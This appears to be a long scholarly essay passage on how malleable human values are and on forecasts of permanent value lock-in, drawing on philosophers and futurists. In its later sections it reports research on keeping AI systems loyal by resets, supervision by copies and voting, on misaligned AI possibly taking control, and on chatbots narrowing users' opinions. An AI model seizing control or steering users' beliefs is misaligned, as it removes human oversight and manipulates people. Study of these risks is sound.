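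Conant argues that people's ability to judge some things for themselves stands in the way of total control, and his account doesn't rely on a fixed human essence. This ability may explain why thought reform convinced Jane Darrow, a Canadian teacher in Lifton's study, that she had been evil, but never fully convinced her that she was a spy. She could check the spying charge against her memory, but had no similar way to check whether her life had been evil.

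This ability protects people's grasp of facts better than their values. A government can teach its citizens to despise foreigners without making them miscount fingers. It may need to lie about the foreigners, but it can choose lies that few citizens can check. During the Spanish Civil War, Orwell saw British newspapers report great battles where there had been no fighting. Conant describes how intellectuals in Britain believed only the accounts their own parties approved.

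### Which values resist change

The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the idea of an inborn human nature in *The Blank Slate* (2002). He argued that evolution has given people everywhere traits such as a preference for their own children, a desire for status and resentment of cheats. He thought that governments that treated people as blank slates did great harm when their subjects failed to turn out as planned.

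Pinker cites twin studies, but these can't settle how far a whole society's values can change. His kibbutz example is more useful because parents there rejected the children's houses. Most children raised by the Shakers likewise rejected celibacy. People seem to resist outlooks that require them to give up sex or to stop putting their own children first, although family pressure and economic need still filled Tibet's celibate monasteries.

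Hostility to outsiders doesn't seem to meet this kind of resistance, since a man can love his own children and still help to murder his neighbours' children. Pinker himself accepts that people can widen or narrow the circle of those whose interests they care about. Human nature may therefore make some values hard to remove but fail to reliably protect the ones that would stop a tyrant.

The German-born political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had fled the Nazis, was less sure that human nature could withstand attempts to change it. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she argued that totalitarian governments ultimately aimed to transform human nature itself, and that the concentration camps were their laboratories for doing so. The guards tried to destroy spontaneity, a person's power to begin something that nobody could have predicted from his circumstances. The model citizen of such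 a state would merely react, like Pavlov's dog. But the camps didn't give prisoners a new outlook. Arendt wrote that totalitarian regimes, acting on the belief that everything is possible, had so far proved only that everything can be destroyed.

In October 1956 Hungarians rose against their communist government. Students and writers, among the people the government had favoured most, took the lead and demanded freedom and an end to official lies. Writing in 1958, Arendt thought the uprising seemed to confirm that a longing for freedom and truth would survive even overwhelming indoctrination, though she did not treat the question as settled.

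Her caution was justified. The communists nationalised most Hungarian schools only in 1948, so a twenty-year-old student in 1956 had started school under a different system, and his parents and teachers remembered life before communist rule. The uprising shows that about eight years of intense teaching had not removed many people's wish for liberty, though it can't show what eighty years would do. Orwell worried about that longer period in his 1939 review, and it is the one that matters for forecasts of permanent totalitarianism.

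### Morality that depends on conditions

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell accept that evolution shaped human morality but deny that it fixed how far people's concern for others can extend. Many organisms develop differently in different surroundings. Some water fleas, for example, grow protective spines or helmets if they detect chemical traces of predators.

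Buchanan and Powell think that moral development can depend on danger in a similar way. People tend to develop an exclusive morality, which favours their own group, if outsiders seem likely to attack or infect them or compete with them for scarce resources. People who are safe and prosperous, and whose institutions let them cooperate with strangers, can develop a more inclusive morality. They may then come to think that foreigners, minorities and even animals deserve moral concern for their own sake.

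A planner who wanted people to treat strangers decently should therefore start by making those people safe. The Ik went back to sharing once they had enough food, which fits this advice, though they may have valued sharing throughout and just had too little to share. Persuasion can also help a little, as the doorstep conversations about immigrants did without making anyone safer or richer.

A planner can also make people feel threatened without putting them in real danger. Nazi propagandists compared Jews to rats and bacilli, and Rwandan broadcasters called Tutsi cockroaches. Such language suggests both infection and attack, the dangers that Buchanan and Powell expect to make morality more exclusive. If they are right, it is easier to make people cruel than kind, because a planner can frighten people with lies but has to provide real safety to make them kinder.

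### What makes manufactured values different?

Skinner's argument is difficult for people who object to manufactured values because every child gets her first values from other people, and leaving her alone only means that someone else will influence her. Several philosophers have tried to identify what is special about manufactured values, and it helps to test their answers on one invented case.

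Ruth grows up in a strict farming sect. Her elders choose what she reads and teach her that outsiders are damned. They end her schooling at fourteen, much as American law has let Amish parents do since 1972. At twenty she joins the sect as a full member. At forty, after much thought, she says she is glad that her parents raised her this way.

The writer C. S. Lewis judged such cases by the teachers' relationship to what they taught. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagined a future group, the Conditioners, who could give later generations any conscience they liked. He reasoned roughly as follows:

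1. Earlier teachers passed on values that they believed they had to obey themselves.
2. The Conditioners would decide which values people should have, so they would not be bound by any.
3. People whom no values bind have only their impulses to guide them.
4. So the Conditioners' impulses would end up ruling everyone else.

Lewis compared the older kind of teacher to a grown bird teaching young birds to fly, and the Conditioners to a poultry keeper. Ruth's elders are like the grown bird, since they live by the rules they taught her. They seem to meet Lewis's standard, even though they controlled nearly everything she heard. A cynic who taught children kindness for money would fare worse under it.

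Step 2 is also doubtful, because people who plan other people's values usually have strong values themselves. Trotsky believed in communism, and Benedict lived by the obedience he demanded of his monks. Lewis expected the Conditioners to see through their own consciences once they knew how to manufacture one, but a woman can know that her parents taught her to care about justice and still care about it.

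The philosopher Alfred Mele focused on how people acquire their values. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he imagined two gifted philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has freely come to value philosophy above almost everything else and works extremely hard. Beth has other interests and publishes less. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly instill Ann's values in Beth overnight and remove any of Beth's own values that compete with them. Beth wakes up eager to work, and when she reflects on her new values, she fully approves of them.

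Ann and Beth now have similar values and equally strong reasons for what they do. Mele nevertheless concluded that Ann is autonomous in this part of her life and Beth is not, because of how each acquired her values. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess her values and gave her new ones that she could not in practice give up. Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, thought instead that the origin of someone's desires makes no difference if she wholeheartedly identifies with them.

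Frankfurt's view would make Ruth's approval decisive. Mele's example fits her less neatly, because her parents had no earlier values to erase. At three, she also had no developed ability to assess values that they could bypass, and neither does a child in a liberal family. Ruth's later childhood matters more, because by fourteen she could weigh reasons, and her elders may have either answered her questions or frightened her out of asking them. It also matters whether she could really have given up the faith at twenty, as some young Amish do.

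The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason to put less weight on Ruth's approval. Paul examines experiences, such as having a first child, that teach people what they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. She imagines people who can choose to become vampires. Those who have done it recommend it enthusiastically, but they now have a vampire's tastes, so their enthusiasm doesn't tell someone with human tastes whether to join them.

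Ruth is in a similar position to the vampires, since she approves of her upbringing by standards it gave her. The same is true of a man from a secular family who is glad his parents never took him to church, so Paul's argument weakens one defence of the sect without showing that the sect did anything unusual. The argument applies more directly to Ruth's decision at twenty, when she couldn't know what life outside the sect would be like or what she would value after ten years outside.

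Agnes Callard, another American philosopher, pays more attention to the work people do to change themselves. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who try to acquire values they only partly understand. For example, a student may make himself listen to classical music because he dimly sees that it has something he could come to love.

Callard discussed such changes with Robin Hanson in *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of their podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*. She described a value as a set of dispositions. Someone who values dancing believes it is worthwhile, wants to dance, and may feel loss or jealousy when she can't. Only the belief can be true or false, so Callard doesn't think people can doubt a whole value the way they doubt a belief. Hanson replied that people pick up their values hastily, from parents or films, and should therefore be willing to revise any of them while holding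 others fixed. Callard accepted that people can use some values to question others, but she thought a more radical change comes from learning to value something more fully, which may make other values fade.

By Callard's standard, Ruth may have made the sect's faith her own. Perhaps its prayers bored her at sixteen, and she worked at them for years until they meant something to her. In this way, a person can make a value her own even if someone else planned for her to have it. But Ruth could aspire only to things she had glimpsed, and her elders decided what those would be. She could not have aspired to play the cello, for example, if she had never heard one.

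The researcher Nora Ammann distinguishes three kinds of value change. In value replacement, a new value displaces an old one, as when a meat-eater comes to care about animals and becomes a vegetarian. In value development, a person adds a value without losing any. In value refinement, a person makes an existing value more precise, such as by deciding that honesty forbids misleading people even with true statements.

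Ammann counts a change in values as genuine only if it could have gone differently. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to support a powerful state that can keep the peace. Her early feelings influence her later outlook but don't determine it. Ammann also argues that people inevitably meet situations they had never imagined and have to form new values about them.

Ammann argues that the legitimacy of a value change depends on how far the process leaves a person able to shape her own values, for example by questioning the change and altering course. Beth's brainwashers gave her no chance to do this. Ruth seems to have refined her childhood faith, which is less drastic than replacing it, but her elders limited what she could read and how easily she could earn a living elsewhere. If they had let her read freely and promised to welcome her at home whatever she decided,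 she could have acquired the same faith legitimately.

Ammann's test seems the most useful of these standards, but it doesn't draw a sharp line between manufactured values and others. It counts against parents who have no plan for their son's values but beat him for asking questions, and it allows a school to teach tolerance deliberately if pupils can argue back. Ruth's elders could object that the test depends on questioning one's values being important, when they think obeying God matters more. A defender could answer that even the elders want Ruth to believe for good reasons, but they may not agree that free inquiry is the best way to find those reasons.

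### Does plasticity count against moral truth?

Moral realists hold that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie rejected this view in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), partly because of what he called the argument from relativity:

1. Moral codes differ greatly between societies and periods.
2. One explanation is that there are objective values, but many societies have perceived them very badly.
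3. Another is that people's moral codes reflect the ways of life they take part in.
4. The second explanation is better.
5. So we have some reason to doubt that there are objective values.

Mackie's example was monogamy. He thought people approve of it because they live monogamously, rather than living monogamously because they have discovered that it is right. He acknowledged that scientists disagree too, but thought they usually do so because their evidence is inadequate. He did not think inadequate evidence explained most moral disagreements.

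Plasticity makes the argument more personal. If Ruth had grown up in a secular family, she might now think that her sect's rules were wrong. But upbringing can also give people true beliefs. A child in 1300 learned that the sun goes round the earth, and a child today learns the opposite, yet astronomers can check which is right. Ruth's difficulty is that she may have no similar way to check her values.

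Realists often reply that we should expect moral disagreement even if there are moral truths, because many things distort people's judgement. A slave owner had an obvious financial motive for thinking slavery was just. Propaganda, fear and false beliefs about the facts can also mislead people, and many apparent disagreements about values turn out to be disagreements about facts. The success of some indoctrination fits this reply, since governments achieved it partly by distorting what people believe.

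But realists need to identify these distortions without assuming which moral view is correct, which they can do by pointing to factual errors, selfish motives or bans on criticism. They also need some reason to think that people would agree if these influences disappeared. The disagreement Brandt found with the Hopi over animal suffering might remain, though a single uncertain case can't settle the question.

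The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that the long-term spread of liberal values is evidence for moral realism. Many societies have abolished slavery and extended rights to women, as we might expect if people were gradually discovering moral truths. But in the World Values Survey, countries' values have grown further apart since 1981. And as Buchanan and Powell suggest, greater safety could make people more inclusive, whether or not inclusive values are true.

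The plasticity of moral outlooks is some evidence against moral realism, but it doesn't refute it. It is a bigger problem for realists who rely heavily on moral intuitions, since people with different upbringings may find opposite judgements obvious. Realists who can explain why one upbringing gives people better moral judgement than another are in a stronger position.

If no outlook is objectively correct, people can still talk about value drift, but they have to say what values are drifting from. A historian can use the values of Swedes in 1900 as a standard without endorsing them. A grandmother may judge her grandchildren's values by her own and regret that they differ, while the grandchildren are glad they do. Hanson's standard is whether a culture's values help it survive. A less partisan standard would be the values people would hold if they knew the relevant facts and could hear all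 sides, though they might still reach different conclusions.

Rorty denied any neutral standard for choosing between O'Brien and a liberal, but he remained committed to liberalism. *Revisiting truth and freedom in Orwell and Rorty* likewise finds no positive connection between realism about truth and political liberalism. A liberal who rejects moral realism can therefore still oppose a change that would make people crueller. She can say that the change conflicts with her values and point out any lies or intimidation used to produce it, but she can't claim to have an argument that would convince O'Brien.

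## Forecasts of value change made permanent by design

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, O'Brien tortures Winston because the Party wants to change Winston's mind. A ruler can also get loyal subjects by replacing disloyal people with others who already agree with him. Panel studies suggest that adults rarely change their outlook for good. Such stubbornness would make it harder for a ruler to change people's minds, but it wouldn't stop him from replacing them.

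Rulers have long replaced some people by killing or exiling opponents and choosing whom to promote. Since 2008, several writers have forecast that technology will make this far more precise, so that a government could keep its values in force for thousands or even millions of years.

### Why totalitarian governments softened

The American economist Bryan Caplan made one such forecast in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He described totalitarian governments as trying to turn ordinary, rather selfish people into willing servants. In his view they needed terror because most people did not want to change and some, such as those born aristocrats, could not. The terror mostly turned people against their rulers, so Caplan's forecast doesn't assume that indoctrination works.

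Caplan asked why the main totalitarian governments had not lasted longer. Foreign armies removed Hitler. The Soviet and Chinese governments were very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were better. Caplan concluded that these systems softened because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them.

Nikita Khrushchev, who followed Stalin, released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers. His successors silenced public discussion of the party's crimes but did not bring back mass killing. By 1985 few reliable veterans of Stalin's time were left, and the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who began moderate reforms and lost control of them. In China, Deng Xiaoping let peasants farm largely for themselves within a few years of Mao's death.

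Caplan thought such leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people abroad were richer and happier. A government can avoid the comparison by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it falls behind its rivals in wealth and weapons. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind, and its officials would never see a better way of life, so it could stagnate safely for centuries.

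But foreign comparisons can't be the whole explanation. Stalin's colleagues began releasing prisoners within weeks of his death in 1953. They had good reason to fear the terror, since he had killed many senior communists. The leaders of a world state would have the same reason to make politics less deadly, even if they had never heard of a freer country.

### Choosing who rules

Caplan expected new technology to help totalitarian governments mainly by solving the problem of succession. He worried more about the technologies in the table than about better surveillance, which he thought would add little because the later Soviet Union had kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year.

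| Technology | Use to a totalitarian party | Does it change existing minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Find secret sceptics before they reach high office | No |
| Psychiatric drugs | Make people docile but still productive | Yes |
| Genetic tests | Keep out people inclined to think for themselves | No |
| State control of reproduction | Breed loyal citizens and raise them in orphanages | No |
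| Longer lives | Keep the same leader in power | No |

Only the drugs depend on how malleable adults are. An invented example shows what genetic tests might do. Suppose a party picks a new leader at random every 25 years, and anyone from the most liberal 16 per cent of the population would dismantle the system. The party then has about an even chance of surviving the four changes of leader in a century.

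Now suppose the party knows exactly how each person's genes affect their political outlook, and that genes account for 40 per cent of the variation. If it bars the half of the population with the most liberal genes, would-be reformers fall to about 4 per cent of those eligible. The party then has an even chance of surviving about 18 changes of leader, or 450 years, without changing anyone's mind.

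Breeding citizens would come closer to Orwell's example of breeding hornless cows. If a state with the same knowledge picked the most obedient of ten embryos for every birth, the next generation would be about 0.7 standard deviations more obedient on average. That is five times the inherited effect of the imaginary purge of people who wanted liberty. Geneticists have nothing like this knowledge. Even if genes might incline the children to obey, the state would still have to teach them whom to obey.

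Peter Huber argued in 1994 that Orwell had misjudged technology, since photocopiers and fax machines helped people in communist countries to organise and learn about the outside world. Caplan replied that future inventions might work differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than today's separate countries do. Caplan agreed that a world government would probably begin as a democracy, but feared that if it decayed, no free countries would be left to undermine it.

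Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand, though he admitted that his numbers were guesswork. He lowered the estimate to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. If those were the only two possibilities, his figures would imply about a one in five chance of a world state. Cheap and accurate genetic screening under extensive government control raised his estimate only to 10 per cent, so his forecast depends much more on world government than on genetics.

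### Shulman's loyal copies

Genetic tests and brain scans would still leave a new leader free to change his mind once in office. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how a government might prevent that too. An emulation is a piece of software that reproduces the behaviour of a particular human brain. Nobody has built one, but a roadmap that Shulman cites suggested that it might be possible by the middle of this century. An organisation could use emulations like this:

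1. Scan the brain of someone with suitable skills and loyalties, and save the resulting mind.
2. Test copies of it with questions and staged situations, and inspect the software while they respond.
3. If they prove loyal, make as many more copies as an army, a police force and a civil service need.
4. After each copy has worked for a short time, delete it and start a fresh one from the saved version.

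The last step stops values from drifting. An emulation with a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning disloyal on any given day would have about a 30 per cent chance of turning at some point in ten years. If a fresh copy replaced it every morning, the risk would not build up. A police force of a million would still have about a hundred disloyal copies on a typical day, but none of them would have more than a day to plot.

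The copies would have to accept deletion, and Shulman thought some people already hold views that would let them do so. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believes this may regard deletion as no worse than a night he can't remember.

The scheme selects minds and prevents experience from changing them, so it works even if people aren't malleable at all. Copying would also make weak methods of persuasion much more powerful. Lifton found only one true convert from the Chinese prisons, which was a poor result for them, but a government that could make a million copies of him would need only one.

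Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations willing to die for their shared aims, and he expected competition to favour such groups. Their members would never steal from one another or refuse to be replaced by a fresher copy. A superorganism might also risk a war that killed nine-tenths of its members, because it could soon replace them. He thought such a group could enforce a liberal constitution as easily as a permanent tyranny.

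Robin Hanson, who has written at length about an economy of emulations, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that sharing values has drawbacks. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge them again. An organisation that keeps returning to one saved mind loses much of what its copies have learned and gets a worker who is passable at everything. Minds built for extreme loyalty might also be less mentally agile. Hanson pointed out that species and human organisations share values closely in small units, such as a team, and much less in large ones, such as a nation.

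He also thought that property, contracts and trade would secure most of the same gains. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end its life when it could no longer pay for computer time. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from copies of other people, and extending those rights to copies of the same person would require little more.

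Hanson's reply gives reason to think competition is less likely to produce huge groups with identical values. It applies less to a government that has already defeated its rivals, because that government could accept dull officials in order to have safe ones.

### MacAskill's molten glass

The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill popularised the idea of value lock-in in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compared civilisation to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape until it cools and sets, and called this pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity". He used "plasticity" to mean that a society's dominant values could still turn out in many ways, rather than to describe what any one person could come to value.

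One of his examples comes from ancient China, where Confucians, Legalists and many other schools competed for influence until the Qin state conquered its rivals in 221 BC. The Qin favoured Legalism, but the Han dynasty that followed made Confucianism the official doctrine, which it remained for much of the next two thousand years. The civil service examinations helped sustain it, because ambitious young men had to learn the classics to pass. The court abolished the examinations in 1905, the last dynasty fell in 1912, and students were soon campaigning against Confucian morality. Officials had kept the doctrine in place by teaching it to each generation, but they had never made it impossible to change.

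To compare such changes, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, define significance as the average value that some feature of the world adds per unit of time, and persistence as how long it lasts. Contingency is, roughly, the share of that time during which the world would otherwise have lacked the feature. The long-term value of bringing it about is then

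significance × persistence × contingency.

Suppose ending slavery makes the world better by 10 units a year for a thousand years. If slavery would otherwise have lasted another 300 years, contingency (the share of the thousand years for which it would have lasted) is 0.3, and the abolitionists achieved 10 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 3,000 units. If it would have ended 20 years later anyway, contingency is 0.02 and they achieved only 200. A campaign just before values become permanent could matter enormously, because the values that lost could never be adopted later.

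### Was abolition contingent?

Abolition is MacAskill's main historical example. Slavery had existed in most farming civilisations and was still very profitable when a few Quakers began to campaign against it. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes MacAskill calling one of them, Benjamin Lay, "the paradigm of a moral entrepreneur". In 1738 Lay plunged a sword into a hollowed-out book at a Quaker meeting, splashing red juice over the people around him. Twenty years later, the Quakers of Philadelphia formally turned against slave trading. MacAskill thinks that without such campaigners slavery might still be common.

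Historians were arguing about the causes of abolition long before he wrote. Eric Williams claimed in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery when its sugar colonies were losing their economic importance, which would make the campaigners much less necessary. Seymour Drescher answered in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it in 1807. Abolition in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, owed little to British or American Quakers, because slaves there rose in 1791 and won their freedom, as C. L. R. James described in *The Black Jacobins* (1938).

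Drescher's work and the Dutch case both support MacAskill's view that abolition could easily have failed. The Netherlands was rich and commercial but had no mass movement against slavery, and it kept slavery in its American colonies until 1863. Even if MacAskill is right, it doesn't follow that anyone could have planned abolition. Lay could not have arranged the American Revolution, which gave rise to British abolitionism according to Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006). Brown, whose research MacAskill draws on, argued that the Revolution made Britons anxious about their country's moral standing.

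Abolition also spread partly by force. Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850, after British warships had attacked slave ships in its ports. Many Brazilian planters complied even though their views on slavery had not changed.

Two Crooked Timber reviews also question the larger argument. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of the argument's claims contentious: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history tends to move from plasticity to rigidity. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as legislators for humanity without anyone's consent. It adds that preserving several values to avoid early lock-in is different from accepting that people disagree deeply about morality.

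MacAskill advises keeping values open to change rather than imposing a finished set, because future people will probably understand more than we do. Stein stresses this advice in his review of the book, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*. MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which a safe and stable world debates what a good society would be. He would protect free speech and perhaps stop any one country from becoming too populous. He admits the paradox that people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in.

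In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that MacAskill combines two very different processes. In one, an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world and suppresses every alternative. In the other, many groups compete until the fittest values become the most common, with nobody in charge. MacAskill's remedies target the second process, but a central authority strong enough to limit competition between countries would make the first more likely. This is a serious problem for the long reflection, and it is very similar to Caplan's fear about world government.

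Hanson also denied that immortality makes values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change a great deal. Software can last forever, but programmers keep altering it.

### Lock-in by artificial general intelligence

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) tried to explain how an immortal institution could keep its values. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They define global value lock-in as a change after which powerful actors hold only a few of the values that could have prevailed, and are very unlikely to adopt any others. The lock-in must last at least millions of years, but it may eventually end.

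Finnveden and colleagues examined why past states had been unstable. Foreigners invaded, leaders died, inventions such as the printing press spread new ideas, and soldiers or officials rebelled. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and machines could replace its leaders, soldiers and officials. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure than Caplan that succession matters so much. They cite the researcher Anders Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. But the average may not reflect a few dictators like Stalin and Mao, whose rule ended only when they died.

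An institution would first need an exact record of its values. It could save whole minds and later ask them about situations that a written constitution didn't cover. Computers can protect such records from damage by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority.

The harder problem is keeping the AI systems loyal as they learn. Human values change with hunger, age, social pressure, new information and new arguments. AI systems might escape the first three, but they could hardly do useful work without learning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting them to an earlier state, having less experienced copies supervise them, and making important decisions by majority vote.

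If each of five systems has an independent 1 per cent chance of misjudging what its founders wanted, the chance that at least three, a majority, make the mistake is about 1 in 100,000. But if all five encounter the same persuasive argument against the founders' values, they may all abandon those values, and voting won't help. Finnveden and colleagues accept this limit, but say a sufficiently cautious institution could avoid troublesome arguments by forbidding its systems to think about them, or could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

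They claim that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. It depends on solving alignment, the still unsolved problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They argue that a government without rivals would face an easier version of the problem, because its systems could be slow and expensive and would not need to exceed human intelligence. If the designers fail to solve it, AI systems with unintended goals might take control instead.

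Such an institution could keep its values in force without changing what ordinary people value, as long as it watched them closely enough to stop them building dangerous weapons or a rival government. Its values would still guide the society even if a billion citizens hated them for a million years. The findings about schools, sects and prisons give little reason to expect this kind of lock-in to fail, because it requires only that the public comply.

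### Feedback between chatbots and their users

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a danger that depends entirely on changing existing minds and requires no dictator. Language models learn from what people write, and people learn from the models' answers. If a chatbot's answer partly repeats what similar users told it, a user who treats that answer as independent evidence counts the same evidence twice.

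In their mathematical model, one AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate a quantity. Each person makes her own rough measurements, tells the AI her current estimate and takes the AI's combined estimate into account. Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ how much weight each person gives the AI's. On each trip from the people to the AI and back, the weight of old evidence is multiplied by

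(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is 0.9, old evidence counts for less on every trip, and everyone eventually learns the truth from new measurements. If it is 1.1, old evidence counts for more than a hundred times its original weight after 50 trips. Chance errors in the first measurements then outweigh everything learned later, and the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 people, the number exceeds 1 once both weights are above 0.1. But people may trust the AI less as the number of users grows, and they can check facts elsewhere.

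The researchers also simulated a hundred people with a small language model and had them repeatedly consult an "authority" that summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, including whether a shrinking population is good for the young, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people got no new evidence and were told how far to trust the authority, so real people might not behave this way.

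To get evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. They picked out ideas about morality, politics or religion and built a tree of all the ideas they found, with similar ones on nearby branches. They measured diversity as the typical distance between two ideas on the tree. The trend in diversity turned downwards after each of the three updates they could test.

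The other results are mixed. Over the whole year, the diversity of these ideas fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, updates appeared to reduce diversity on all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically reliable. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know what caused the drops. People may also ask a chatbot about fewer moral topics without changing their values.

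Trials published since then, including the June 2026 preprint in which AI systems out-persuaded debate champions, confirm one half of the loop, that AI can change opinions. They didn't test the other half, whether the changed opinions return to the models and spread. The mathematical model also concerns a question with a true answer. People can get stuck on a wrong estimate this way, but it is less clear that they would come to care about different things.

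### Making people kinder

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have proposed a benevolent version of engineered value change, which they call moral enhancement. They set it out in a 2008 article and in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012):

1. It is easier to harm many people than to help them, and technology keeps making it easier.
2. Human morality evolved in small groups, so people care too little about strangers and future generations.
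3. Moral teaching has been too slow to correct this.
4. So scientists should also look for biological ways to make people more altruistic and fair.

In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that biomedical treatments to improve people's morals, if safe and effective, should be compulsory, because the people who most needed them would be the least likely to volunteer. They placed some hope in oxytocin and in drugs that act on serotonin, though the evidence for both has turned out to be weak.

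Even a very good treatment might not prevent a catastrophe. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if he could, and the treatment cures 99 per cent of such people. In a country of 100 million people, it would reduce the number of potential killers from a hundred to one, and that one person might still cause a catastrophe.

The British philosopher John Harris objected in 2011 that moral enhancement would threaten people's freedom to do wrong, and he saw no virtue in doing right without that freedom. He also thought that people become better mainly by reasoning, for instance by learning that a racial prejudice rests on false beliefs. Persson and Savulescu replied that some people are kind by temperament and nobody considers them less free, so a treatment might make others kinder and still leave them to decide what to do.

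They also imagined a "God Machine" that reads everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to commit a terrible crime. If a man is about to murder someone, the machine changes his intention at the last moment, and he believes he changed his own mind. They accepted that this would take away his freedom to murder but thought the loss might be worth it. The machine would not need to improve anyone's values, since it could keep overriding the same man's decisions for the rest of his life.

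Parents might one day select embryos for kindness, which would change who is born rather than persuade anyone to be kinder. Caplan would let parents rather than governments make genetic choices, because parents want different things, while governments might all want obedience. But parents sometimes make the same choice. After ultrasound scans let Chinese parents learn the sex of a fetus, so many of them aborted girls that by the mid-2000s the country had nearly 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls.
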